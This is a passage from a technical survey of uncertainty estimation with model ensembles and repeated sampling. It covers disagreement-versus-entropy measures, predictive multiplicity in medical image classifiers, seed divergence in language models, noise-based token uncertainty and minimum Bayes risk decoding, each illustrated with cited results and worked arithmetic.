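| Input | Members' probabilities of A | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tie | 0.52, 0.53, 0.51, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.524 | 0.998 | 0.0003 |
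| Disputed boundary | 0.95, 0.90, 0.07, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.524 | 0.998 | 0.49 |

For the agreed tie, all members place the input close to the boundary. More labelled examples like it would probably not help, though a sharper image or an extra measurement might. For the disputed input, most members are confident but draw the boundary in different places, so one labelled example nearby would be strong evidence against some of them. Balabanov and Linander call the first case "known-uncertain" and the second "unknown".

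Counting only each member's first choice ignores its margin over the other labels, so *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports both the rate at which pairs of members choose different labels and a measure equal to mutual information. The pairwise rate underestimates how much the members differ, but it measures whether the decision would change.

### Predictive multiplicity

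Research on predictive multiplicity studies these label changes directly. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the wider subject and traces it to Leo Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect in 2001. It extends the Rashomon set, described earlier in terms of error, to models that perform similarly on every chosen measure. It treats conflicting labels as one of many ways such models can differ.

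In their review, Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish a developer's arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, from conventions, such as starting from a popular pre-trained network. They note that conventions make models from different developers behave alike. An experiment that varies only the seed therefore measures just one source of conflict, because it holds the conventional choices fixed.

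A conflict between models can matter to the person being classified even if overall accuracy is high. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models strongly conflict about an individual, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person, and that this raises concerns under the European Union's rules for high-risk systems. Haghighat and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries and this variation disproportionately affected people from minority groups. However, having many good models does not imply many conflicts. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the severity of multiplicity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, and may be much lower than worst-case analysis suggests.

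### Equally accurate classifiers of medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured conflicts on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture (ConvNeXt, EfficientNetB2, GC ViT or ResNet50), 1,000 in total. All started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

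Whether the networks count as equally good depends partly on the statistical test. Only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best in their group, judging by whether confidence intervals overlapped. This test is lenient, particularly for breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image, was stricter. Under it, only 12% of the other ConvNeXt networks for abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images.

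The 50 networks disagreed on the label for 1.2% of images in the most stable combination, blood cells with ConvNeXt, and for 50% in the least stable, breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2, counting images where only one network differed. Two randomly chosen networks disagreed much less often, on 0.4% and 10.6% of images in the same two cases. The next table gives this pairwise rate for ConvNeXt.

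| Images | Training images | Average error | Two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 0.8% | 0.37% |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 4.8% | 3.65% |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 97,477 | 8.6% | 4.07% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | at least 16.9% | 2.95% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 12.9% | 7.14% |

The smallest dataset had the most conflicts, but the amount of data does not explain the other differences. The blood cell dataset had far fewer conflicts than the retinal scan dataset despite having far fewer training images, presumably because the task is easier.

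Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if an ensemble is well calibrated, two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong. The CT figures roughly match this. The X-ray networks disagreed far less often than they erred, so they must have made mostly the same mistakes. Each X-ray finding is either present or absent, so when two networks disagree, exactly one is wrong, and on average each is wrong in half of the disagreements. A network was therefore wrong on about 1.5% of the labels while a second network disagreed with it, which is fewer than one in ten of its errors. For breast ultrasound, the same calculation gives about 28% of errors.

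The researchers then tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that labelled an image only when every member agreed. Larger ensembles labelled fewer images but were generally more accurate on those they labelled. For CT scans with ConvNeXt, two single networks gave the same label for 96.35% of images. When an ensemble of ten labelled an image, another ensemble of ten gave the same label 97.65% of the time.

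The improvement is larger than it looks, because nearly all of the remaining 2.35% must be images on which the other ensemble abstained rather than chose the opposite label. Even on an image that divides all possible networks evenly, two independent groups of ten would unanimously choose opposite labels only about twice in a million trials. Abstention probably also explains why agreement on breast ultrasound with ResNet50 fell from 89.99% to 87.85%. Requiring unanimity did not filter out images that every network got wrong, and these remained common among the X-rays.

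A rule that also uses confidence can send some of the unanimous cases to an expert. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* combines the ensemble's margin with how much each member's prediction changes when small noise perturbs the input's internal representation. In tests on fine-tuned language models, ensembles left substantially fewer errors unchecked than single models did, but sent moderately more cases to the expert.

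Lockfisch and colleagues trained another 500 networks to study model capacity, comparing EfficientNetB0, with 5.3 million parameters, with EfficientNetB4, with 19.5 million. Networks disagreed less where the larger model was more accurate, although earlier theoretical work had suggested that more complex models would disagree more because they can draw more intricate boundaries. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and this share by 12.8 points. Accuracy and stability barely changed on the other three datasets, but the larger network still changed which patients were affected by disagreement. The level of agreement changed on 13.4% of the X-rays, for example.

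### Adapter ensembles on multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the option letters serve as labels. Balabanov and Linander fine-tuned an ensemble of five LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. They tracked the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information over ten epochs. They also tested the ensemble on the social science and the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects that they had not used for training.

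The loss on unseen CommonsenseQA questions was lowest at epoch 3 and then rose, which normally means that training has gone on too long. It rose because ensemble members became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. But they often became confident in different wrong answers. By epoch 6, the ensemble was almost certain of most of its correct answers, and nearly all of its errors had high mutual information. Disagreement between members had become a better sign of error, even though the average probabilities had become worse.

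On the science and mathematics questions, by contrast, many wrong answers at epoch 3 had high entropy and low mutual information, because the five adapters agreed on a broad spread of probability over the options. Many still did at epoch 10. These questions have one correct answer, and Balabanov and Linander attribute the broad predictions to a lack of precise knowledge. This uncertainty is epistemic in the everyday sense, but the formula counts it as aleatoric because all five adapters share it. Checking only for disagreement would have missed these errors, whereas the entropy of the average would have flagged them. On social science questions, more of the doubtful answers moved towards high mutual information as training continued.

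The results are histograms, so they do not measure how much better disagreement finds errors than entropy does. Mutual information is one of the two parts of the average prediction's entropy, so it can never exceed that entropy. Every answer with high mutual information therefore also has high entropy, and a filter based on entropy alone might have caught the same errors.

### Whether disagreement adds to the entropy of the average

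The section on measurement gave one minus the highest average probability as the score for refusing likely errors. The reason is that, if each member is equally likely to have the right probabilities and the system returns label c, the probability of an error is

average over members of [1 − pₘ(c)] = 1 − p̄(c)

where p̄(c) is the average probability of c. Only the average matters, so disagreement adds nothing. In the earlier example, A has a 47.6% chance of being wrong both on the agreed tie and on the disputed input. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, extend this to other ways of counting mistakes, as long as the uncertainty score uses the same loss as the evaluator. With two labels, entropy and 1 − p̄(c) rank inputs identically, and with more labels they can differ somewhat.

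However, if the members disagree strongly on inputs where their average prediction is overconfident, disagreement can reveal errors that entropy misses. A 2023 ImageNet comparison showed that whether this happens depends on how the members are made.

Schweighofer and colleagues used EfficientNet classifiers and produced ensemble members in four ways. Two methods drew 2,000 versions of the last layer, one with dropout and the other with cSG-HMC, which collects posterior samples during repeated cycles of noisy training. The third used ten separate last layers, and the fourth used ten complete networks with different architectures. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones.

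| Members | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Expected KL divergence between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| cSG-HMC, last layer | 0.700 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.867 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Ten last layers | 0.910 | 0.661 | 0.824 |
| Ten complete networks | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.795 |

Mutual information beat entropy only for cSG-HMC, where entropy was unusually weak. Even there, its score of 0.758 was lower than entropy's score with any other sampler. These scores are not perfectly comparable, since each set of members makes different mistakes, but they suggest that disagreement mostly compensated for a poor average. Disagreement was least useful when the members were ten last layers on one shared network, which can differ only in how they weight the same features.

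Disagreement did better at recognising unusual inputs. ImageNet-A is a set of ordinary photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. For cSG-HMC, mutual information separated them from standard images with an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.677 for entropy. For dropout, the figures were 0.829 and 0.795. The two scores were nearly equal for the ten complete networks, but mutual information was again much worse for the ten last layers, at 0.694 against 0.819. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information the more informative score for recognising images from outside the training dataset.

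Disagreement between models can identify errors far better than entropy when the target is a distribution of answers. In *Wrong Together* (2026), several language models simulated users' responses. Real users give varied answers, so high entropy need not indicate a mistake. Disagreement between the models predicted which estimated differences were invalid with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of the pooled responses and 0.63 for the gap between the most common responses. But sending humans the 20% of cases with the most disagreement reduced the share of invalid estimates only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

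### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Tests of error detection do not show whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty, because no one knows the true amount. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets but generates the outcomes from known distributions, so that the correct posterior can be calculated. It compares 17 methods with that posterior on 312 tasks. The tasks involve predicting numbers, so there are no labels to rank, and the results apply to classification only by analogy.

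The benchmark defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the expected loss. For squared error, this is

posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)²

Suppose the true value has a posterior mean of 10 and a variance of 1, but the model predicts 13. The reducible expected loss is the variance plus the squared difference between the prediction and the posterior mean, or 1 + 9 = 10. If all the ensemble members predict values close to 13, their spread is almost zero and reflects neither term.

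The rank correlation between the methods' estimates and the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method's estimate tracked the posterior variance more closely than the true epistemic uncertainty, because it largely missed the error in the prediction itself. Similarly, if all members of an ensemble classifier have the same wrong decision boundary, their rankings will be stable even where the labels are wrong.

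To test the effect of distance from the training data, the researchers trained the methods on white wines and used their epistemic estimates to recognise red ones. An ensemble of networks had an AUROC of 0.968, but a measure of distance from the training data, which needs no ensemble, reached 0.982. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at equal distances, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.666, though this was still the best of the 17 methods and its members did disagree more on red wines. The two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best scored only 0.547 and 0.534, close to chance. A high score for recognising unfamiliar inputs may therefore reflect little more than distance, and does not establish that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

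### Which labels the members dispute

A single number also hides which labels are in dispute. A doctor may not mind doubt between two harmless conditions but would want to know about doubt between a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens divide mutual information into a contribution from each label. Let μₖ be the average probability of label k across members and σₖ² its variance. They approximate the entropy near the average prediction by a quadratic, which gives

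Cₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ), with Σₖ Cₖ ≈ mutual information (in nats)

In the first ensemble from the section on measurement, three members ranked A first and two ranked B first. The contributions are about 0.0043 for A, 0.0057 for B and 0.0004 for C, with variances calculated by dividing by the number of members. They sum to 0.0105, compared with an exact mutual information of 0.0106. Almost all of the disagreement is between A and B.

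Dividing by μₖ is important for rare labels. The variance of a probability cannot exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), so a label with an average probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 however much the members disagree. Cₖ can still approach 0.5 for such a label. But the approximation is least reliable in these cases, because a few high probabilities among many near zero make the distribution very skewed.

Toure and Stephens tested the measure on retinal photographs from people with diabetes, using four grades of disease. Labelling a severe case as mild may lead to a patient losing their sight, while the opposite mistake leads only to another examination. The researchers drew 30 members from a Bayesian network and measured the share of severe cases wrongly labelled as mild or healthy among the images that the system did not refer to a doctor. The table gives this share at 80% coverage and a summary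 over all coverage levels, in which lower is safer.

| Score used for referral | Summary over all coverage levels | Severe cases missed at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Largest variance among the severe grades | 0.606 | 37.9% |
| Largest Cₖ among the severe grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |

Here mutual information did better than entropy, and focusing on the severe grades reduced the summary measure by another third. The system still missed nearly a third of the severe cases it kept.

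The comparison also favours the label-specific score because neither entropy nor mutual information depends on which grades are severe. If some errors do more harm than others, the loss-matching argument of Hofman and colleagues suggests a simpler score, the average probability of a severe grade, which is proportional to the expected harm of calling an image mild. None of the ten referral scores in the experiment used that probability alone, so the experiment does not establish how much the members' disagreement adds once the harm from each error is known.

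The best score also depended on the sampler. With dropout, the largest Cₖ had a summary value of 0.419, hardly better than mutual information at 0.425. A score that counts disagreement only when probability shifts between a mild and a severe grade reached 0.197. This score was also the best with a deep ensemble of five networks, at 0.223, but reached only 0.416 with the original Bayesian network. It resembles rank stability, because probability has to move between two labels for their order to change.

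### When the signal is worth computing for labels

Disagreement among samples is most useful for deciding which labels to collect next. It can identify inputs for which a new label would settle where the boundary lies, and the per-label contributions can show which distinction needs more examples. It is also useful when a person is entitled to a decision that does not depend on a random seed, even if abstaining would barely improve overall accuracy. For refusing probable errors, the average prediction is the natural starting point, and disagreement is worth using only if it improves on that average in tests with the same sampler and the same penalties for errors and abstentions.

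These uses depend on members differing because of missing knowledge. Toure and Stephens tested this by replacing some training labels with random ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty nearly unchanged. That happened when they trained the whole Bayesian network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they froze a pre-trained network and made only its final part Bayesian, mutual information changed by 0.7% to 1.8% for each 1% rise in measured aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement among members built on a frozen network may therefore partly reflect noisy labels. This result may not apply to LoRA adapters, which also rely on frozen weights but change layers throughout the network.

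The signal from label changes is negligible when the margin between the top two labels is many times its spread across samples, when the ensemble members are nearly identical, or when they all score the top labels about equally. When 50 ConvNeXt networks classified blood-cell images, all 50 chose the same label for 98.8% of them.

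## Generated text: which tokens the samples disagree about

A language model writes text by making one classification decision after another. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary given the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. The resulting next-token distribution ranks the whole vocabulary, which has 152,064 tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token instead of drawing one at random.

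Text generation differs from most classification tasks in that several next tokens are often acceptable, so members can disagree without any of them being wrong. The prefix also changes with every token written, which makes the members' rankings harder to compare.

### Scoring the same prefix

Suppose two members continue "The capital of Scotland is". The first gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.51 and Glasgow 0.49, and the second gives the reverse. If each generates its top-ranked city, the first might continue "Edinburgh, on the Firth of Forth" and the second "Glasgow, on the River Clyde". After "on the", the first member ranks "Firth" first and the second ranks "River" first. A position-by-position comparison would count this as a second disagreement, but the two members were continuing different sentences. Given the same prefix, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh, on the", both might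 rank "Firth" first, in which case they disagree only about the city, and only slightly.

Two members that rarely disagree about the next token can still generate different texts. If they decode greedily and choose different tokens at 2% of positions, independently at each position, the chance that their texts are still identical after 100 tokens is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single extra word also shifts every later position. Comparing the finished texts shows that the members diverged somewhere, but differences after that point don't measure disagreement about the same prediction, because the members are continuing different texts.

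We can compare the members at each token by having them all score the same fixed text, given the tokens that precede each position in that text. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, can score all positions in one forward pass, so this requires one pass per member. The result applies only to that text. If one member wrote it, the others may be scoring prefixes that they would rarely have produced themselves.

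### Models trained from different seeds

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) made this comparison with Pythia models, which are small open language models with published checkpoints from many training runs. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and five random seeds per size. All the models scored the same 4,662 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. At each position the researchers calculated the KL divergence between two seeds' next-token distributions, then averaged over seed pairs and positions. They repeated this at checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000 and found four phases.

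| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Tokens by overall frequency, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that begin to depend on the context | Falls sharply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Tokens that depend more on earlier context | Rises slowly, and more in larger models |

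The models' average loss fell throughout training, including the third phase, so they became more accurate while becoming less alike. At step 256 the models agreed closely because they had all learned how common each token is and almost nothing else. Agreement between ensemble members is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless they have had the chance to learn something they could disagree about.

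The study measures divergence between probabilities, not changes in rank. Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because correlations between seeds can mislead. Two untrained models both give nearly uniform predictions, but their small random deviations from uniform are uncorrelated. Two models that have learned only token frequencies, but differ in temperature, are almost perfectly correlated even though their probabilities differ. Likewise, seeds would rank the vocabulary in unrelated orders in the uniform phase, despite their low divergence, and almost identically in the frequency phase. Counting how often the top-ranked token changes could therefore give a different curve from KL divergence, at least early in training.

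They came closest to a ranking in a test on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, where the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pattern over training was broadly the same, but they again measured the divergence between the two probabilities and did not count how often the preferred sentence changed.

Agreement also depended on the next token's frequency and part of speech. During the third phase, the seeds' predictions stayed fairly close where the next token was frequent and diverged sharply where it was rare. For rare tokens, the seeds ended training further apart than they began. They also agreed more before function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than before nouns, adjectives and verbs. Because function words are mostly frequent, the researchers fitted a regression that included both properties, and it supported the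 same conclusions.

The divergence varied widely between positions. It was only 0.013 before "ptions", a fragment that completes a word already begun, about 0.41 before "known" and "whether", and 2.87 before "LEY", a fragment in capitals. Epistemic uncertainty is a natural explanation for high divergence before rare tokens, since each training run has few examples from which to learn when they occur. But the researchers grouped positions by the token that actually followed, while the divergence covers the entire distribution. A high value before nouns therefore means that the seeds disagree at places where a noun comes next, and they may disagree about how likely a noun is at all.

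### Disagreement as a guide for search

If disagreement marks what a model has not learned, it could direct a search towards unfamiliar ideas. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four mathematical problems, including packing 26 circles into a square. A language model writes programs to improve on earlier solutions, a checker scores them, and the model keeps training on those scores during the search. With ordinary training of this kind, the model tends to settle on one familiar approach, so the best score stops improving.

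Five LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B take turns writing programs. All five then score every program, so their predictions at position t share the same prefix. The mutual information of those predictions, MIₜ, measures how much the adapters disagree at that position.

Training needs one number for each response, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its code. Riaz and colleagues average MIₜ over the 7% of positions where it is highest. They argue that most of a program is indentation, brackets and keywords, on which the adapters agree, and that the useful signal comes from a few decisions.

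The cutoff matters only when many positions have small disagreements that add up. If the 93% of positions below the cutoff had no disagreement, the average over the top 7% would be the overall average divided by 0.07. The texts would keep their order, and because the method rescales the scores within each group of texts, the cutoff would have no effect. But suppose the top 700 positions average 0.05 and the remaining 9,300 average 0.004. The small disagreements then total 37.2, slightly more than the 35 from the top positions, and the cutoff removes them.

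The 7% figure is a rough choice. Riaz and colleagues took it from the middle of a range reported for AdaDec, a code-generation method that pauses to re-evaluate a token when entropy is high. Across eight models, AdaDec paused at 3.95% to 11.88% of steps. Those percentages are based on the entropy of single models, so they do not show at how many positions the members of an ensemble disagree.

The method adds a bonus to the training signal for texts with unusually high disagreement. But all five adapters learn from the same texts and scores, so they soon become alike. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that pushes the adapters' A matrices to respond to different directions in the input. On the circle problem, average mutual information in the last epoch was 0.022 with the penalty and 0.0000066 without it. Because the penalty raised disagreement more than 3,000-fold with the same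 base model and task, the value of 0.022 cannot be read as a direct measure of what the model doesn't know.

The best score improved on three of the four problems. For the circles, the sum of the radii rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359, matching the earlier method's best result with far fewer attempts. On the fourth problem, the score fell from 2.6174 to 2.6167. The new method also kept a wider variety of approaches in use on all four. Each result comes from a single random seed. The component test removed the penalty, which also reduced the bonus to almost zero, and no run removed only the bonus. The improvement may therefore come from having five different adapters rather than from rewarding the places where they disagree.

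### Adding noise to one model

Training several adapters is unnecessary if random changes to one model are informative enough. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, create members by adding low-rank noise to selected weight matrices:

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, and U′ contains its eight main output directions, found by singular value decomposition. The entries of ε are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise goes into the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones.

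The original model writes the answer. At each position, two noisy versions then predict the next token from the same prefix, and TokUR splits the entropy of their average into aleatoric and epistemic parts as usual. To score a complete response y, it adds up the values for every position:

U(y) = Σₜ U(next token | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Zhang and colleagues prove that this sum, averaged over the answers the model might write, equals the uncertainty about the complete answer. They assume that the weights are drawn afresh for every token.

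The noise is calculated without training data. As with dropout, the researchers set its size themselves, choosing 0.1 after testing several values. Above about 0.2, the uncertainty scores rose abruptly, which they take as a sign that the noisy models had moved too far from the original. Comparing the ensemble members therefore tests whether predictions stay stable under a disturbance the researchers chose.

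They tested the scores on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (harder problems from various sources). On MATH500 with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, TokUR's epistemic score identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 71.8% for DeepConf, a recent confidence measure, and 55.4% for the model's log-probability. But TokUR's score was summed over tokens, while the other two were averaged. Sums grow with length, and longer answers are more often wrong in these tests. The table gives AUROCs for the same model with the scores calculated as sums and as averages.

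| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, summed | 79.7% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Aleatoric, summed | 80.6% | 75.0% | 83.5% |
| Log-probability, summed | 79.4% | 73.7% | 82.6% |
| Length of the answer alone | 76.3% | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| Epistemic, average per token | 61.6% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Aleatoric, average per token | 57.0% | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| Log-probability, average per token | 55.4% | 69.0% | 53.8% |

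Most of the epistemic sum's apparent success comes from response length. A summed log-probability, which needs no noisy members, does about as well, and counting tokens does nearly as well on the two harder sets. Disagreement does contribute something once length is removed, because the epistemic average beats the aleatoric one by about five points on MATH500 and six on DeepScaleR, though it does worse on the easier arithmetic problems.

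Results outside mathematics were mixed. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, the epistemic sum detected wrong answers to logic puzzles with an AUROC of 71.3%, while none of the ordinary confidence scores exceeded 48%. On programming problems, it reached 60.6%, compared with 63.6% for DeepConf. In a test of factual writing, keeping only the half of responses with the lowest epistemic scores reduced factual precision from 52.4% to 45.3%, whereas selecting by the aleatoric score raised it to 61.5%. Evidently, a model can lack factual knowledge without its next token being sensitive to noise in the attention weights.

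### Whether the members change the text

Knowing where samples disagree is of limited use if the system would write the same text anyway. For example, averaging members' predictions can improve the probabilities without changing which token ranks first at any position. Lin and colleagues measured the probabilities that Bayesian-LoRA, which draws its adapters at random, gave to tokens in the WikiText-2 test set of Wikipedia articles. The loss in the table is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. The uncertain tokens are the 5% for which an ordinary adapter's prediction had the highest entropy.

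| Method | Loss, all tokens | Calibration error, all tokens | Loss, uncertain tokens | Calibration error, uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 1.75 | 1.48 | 5.16 | 1.60 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, one draw | 1.71 | 1.51 | 5.14 | 1.31 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, two draws | 1.66 | 1.41 | 5.12 | 1.26 |

On the uncertain tokens, two draws reduced calibration error by about a fifth, but one draw already achieved most of that reduction, so it came mainly from the different training rather than from combining members. Loss fell from 5.16 to 5.12, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token only from about 0.57% to 0.60%. Entropy is also high where many continuations are acceptable, so the members do not necessarily disagree on these tokens.

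TokUR's scores can help choose among several answers to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues generated many answers to each problem, kept the 10% with the lowest uncertainty and took a majority vote among those. They averaged the scores per token so that longer answers would not score higher just because of their length. With 16 answers per MATH500 problem, the smaller Llama model solved 28.3% of problems using the epistemic score to select answers and 26.4% using log-probability. With 256 answers, the figures were 39.4% and 38.6%. The model solved 25.6% with one answer, so at 256 most of the improvement came from generating more answers, not from using the epistemic score.

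### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Another way to use the members is to look for a text that agrees with what all of them write. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, originally a method for machine translation, starts with several candidate texts and a measure of similarity, u. It returns the candidate with the highest total similarity to the others:

ŷ = argmax over y′ of Σ_y u(y, y′)

Suppose one model generates translations A, B and C. The similarity of A and B is 0.8, of A and C 0.6, and of B and C 0.3. The total similarity to the other translations is 1.4 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.9 for C, so A ranks first. If a second model adds three translations whose similarities to A total 1.8 and to B total 2.5, B overtakes A by 3.6 to 3.2. Adding the second model changes the ranking of complete translations without requiring their tokens to be aligned.

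*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to combine members drawn from a posterior. In sequence-level combination, each member generates its own candidate texts. The system can pool the texts and compare each one with the whole pool, which takes 6,400 comparisons for four members with 20 texts each. It can also compare each text only with those from the same member, which takes 1,600 comparisons, and then add the totals for any text that several members produced. In token-level combination, the system averages the members' next-token probabilities at every step, draws a token from the average and adds it to a prefix that all members share. Twenty texts generated this way need only 400 comparisons.

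Sequence-level and token-level averaging give different probabilities to the same text. Suppose member 1 chooses British spelling with probability 0.9 for each word, member 2 chooses American spelling with probability 0.9, and a text contains the words "colour" and "grey". Sequence-level averaging gives a probability of 0.41 that both spellings are British, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Token-level averaging gives each British spelling a probability of 0.5, so the probability for both is 0.25. It mixes the spellings in half of such texts, while sequence-level averaging mixes them in 18%. The difference arises because "colour" is evidence that member 1 generated the text, but token-level averaging still weights the two members equally at the next word.

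Daheim and colleagues trained translation models from scratch and compared a single model with four models, either drawn from a Gaussian around one solution or forming a deep ensemble. They generated candidate translations by sampling or by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

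| Members | English–German, sampling | English–German, beam search | German–English, sampling | German–English, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 24.30 | 27.53 | 34.53 | 36.07 |
| Four draws around one solution, pooled texts | 24.31 | 27.52 | 34.59 | 35.78 |
| Deep ensemble, pooled texts | 24.70 | 28.99 | 36.03 | 38.30 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged tokens | 23.95 | 28.98 | 34.61 | 38.56 |

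The first three rows use 1,600 comparisons each and the last uses 400. With the same number of comparisons, models drawn around one solution did not consistently improve on a single model. The deep ensemble improved every score, by 1.5 to 2.2 points with beam search. Averaging tokens worked about as well as pooling texts with beam search, but less well with sampling. The single-model baseline for sampling with 400 comparisons scored 23.37 and 33.69.

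Fine-tuning gave different results. With LoRA adapters for Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, four draws around one solution raised English–German BLEU from 19.73 to 20.89, and a deep ensemble reached 21.24. The researchers suggest that a posterior is easier to learn over the small space of adapter weights, and that separate fine-tuning runs may end in the same region. On news summaries, however, the pooled ensemble scored 33.37 on word overlap, slightly below the 33.63 of a single adapter trained with the standard optimiser.

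These results vary with how much the members' texts differ. Daheim and colleagues measured diversity as 100 minus the average BLEU overlap between the members' greedy outputs, and more diverse ensembles clearly tended to translate better. Drawing from a wider Gaussian increased diversity and could improve quality. Checkpoints from one training run also added useful diversity without further training. Because this measure compares complete outputs, it includes all the later differences caused by a single changed token. It can predict whether combining members will help, but it does not count the separate decisions they disagree about.

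The system can also use the similarity totals to decide when to abstain, passing the input to a person if even the best candidate has little in common with the others. With sampled candidates, this worked well for a single model and better for ensembles. With beam search, it failed completely for a single model, probably because beam search tends to return near-copies of the same text, which are similar whether or not the translation is good. Pooling by member was much more reliable with beam search, especially for a deep ensemble, while averaging tokens sometimes failed.

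## Complete answers: repeated prompts, different models and several correct answers

Many commercial language models return only text, without the token probabilities that most methods in the last section need. A user can still rank the candidates by asking the same question several times, grouping answers that mean the same thing into one semantic cluster, and counting the answers in each cluster. Suppose a user asks the question about Scotland's capital ten times, and the model answers "Edinburgh" four times, "It's Edinburgh" twice, "Glasgow" three times and "Aberdeen" once. Edinburgh ranks first with six answers, and the entropy of the three clusters' shares is 1.30 bits.

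Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the model's ranking. If the model answers Edinburgh with probability 0.55 and Glasgow with probability 0.33, as in the background section, Glasgow appears more often than Edinburgh in about 17% of batches of ten, even though the model's ranking never changes.

Software with access to the probabilities can add them within each cluster instead of counting answers, as long as it includes each distinct wording only once. Suppose Edinburgh has three wordings with a probability of 0.2 each and Glasgow has one with 0.4, so Edinburgh leads by 0.6 to 0.4. A formula that adds the probability of every sampled answer, including repeats, gives likely wordings too much weight, because they also appear more often. In effect, it adds squared probabilities, which gives Edinburgh 0.12 and Glasgow 0.16 and reverses the ranking.

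The user can also vary more than the random choice of tokens. Paraphrasing the prompt varies its wording too, and switching to another company's model changes the weights, the training data and usually the architecture.

### Repeating the same prompt

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest of these methods in *When Models Hesitate* and called its signal answer instability. They ran each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, extracted the final answers and calculated their entropy. The prompts were 50 school arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as listing three colours in a particular format. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on every prompt, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs.

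| Five answers | Pairs | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Abstaining whenever the five answers disagreed raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5% and left 81% of the prompts answered. The accuracy figures at different thresholds imply that when the answers split four to one, the majority was right a little less than half the time.

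Any entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5 nats led to the same decisions because the researchers used only five answers per prompt. With five answers, the smallest entropy above zero is that of a four-to-one split, which is just over 0.5 nats, so no prompt can have an entropy between 0 and 0.5. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the method needs little tuning.

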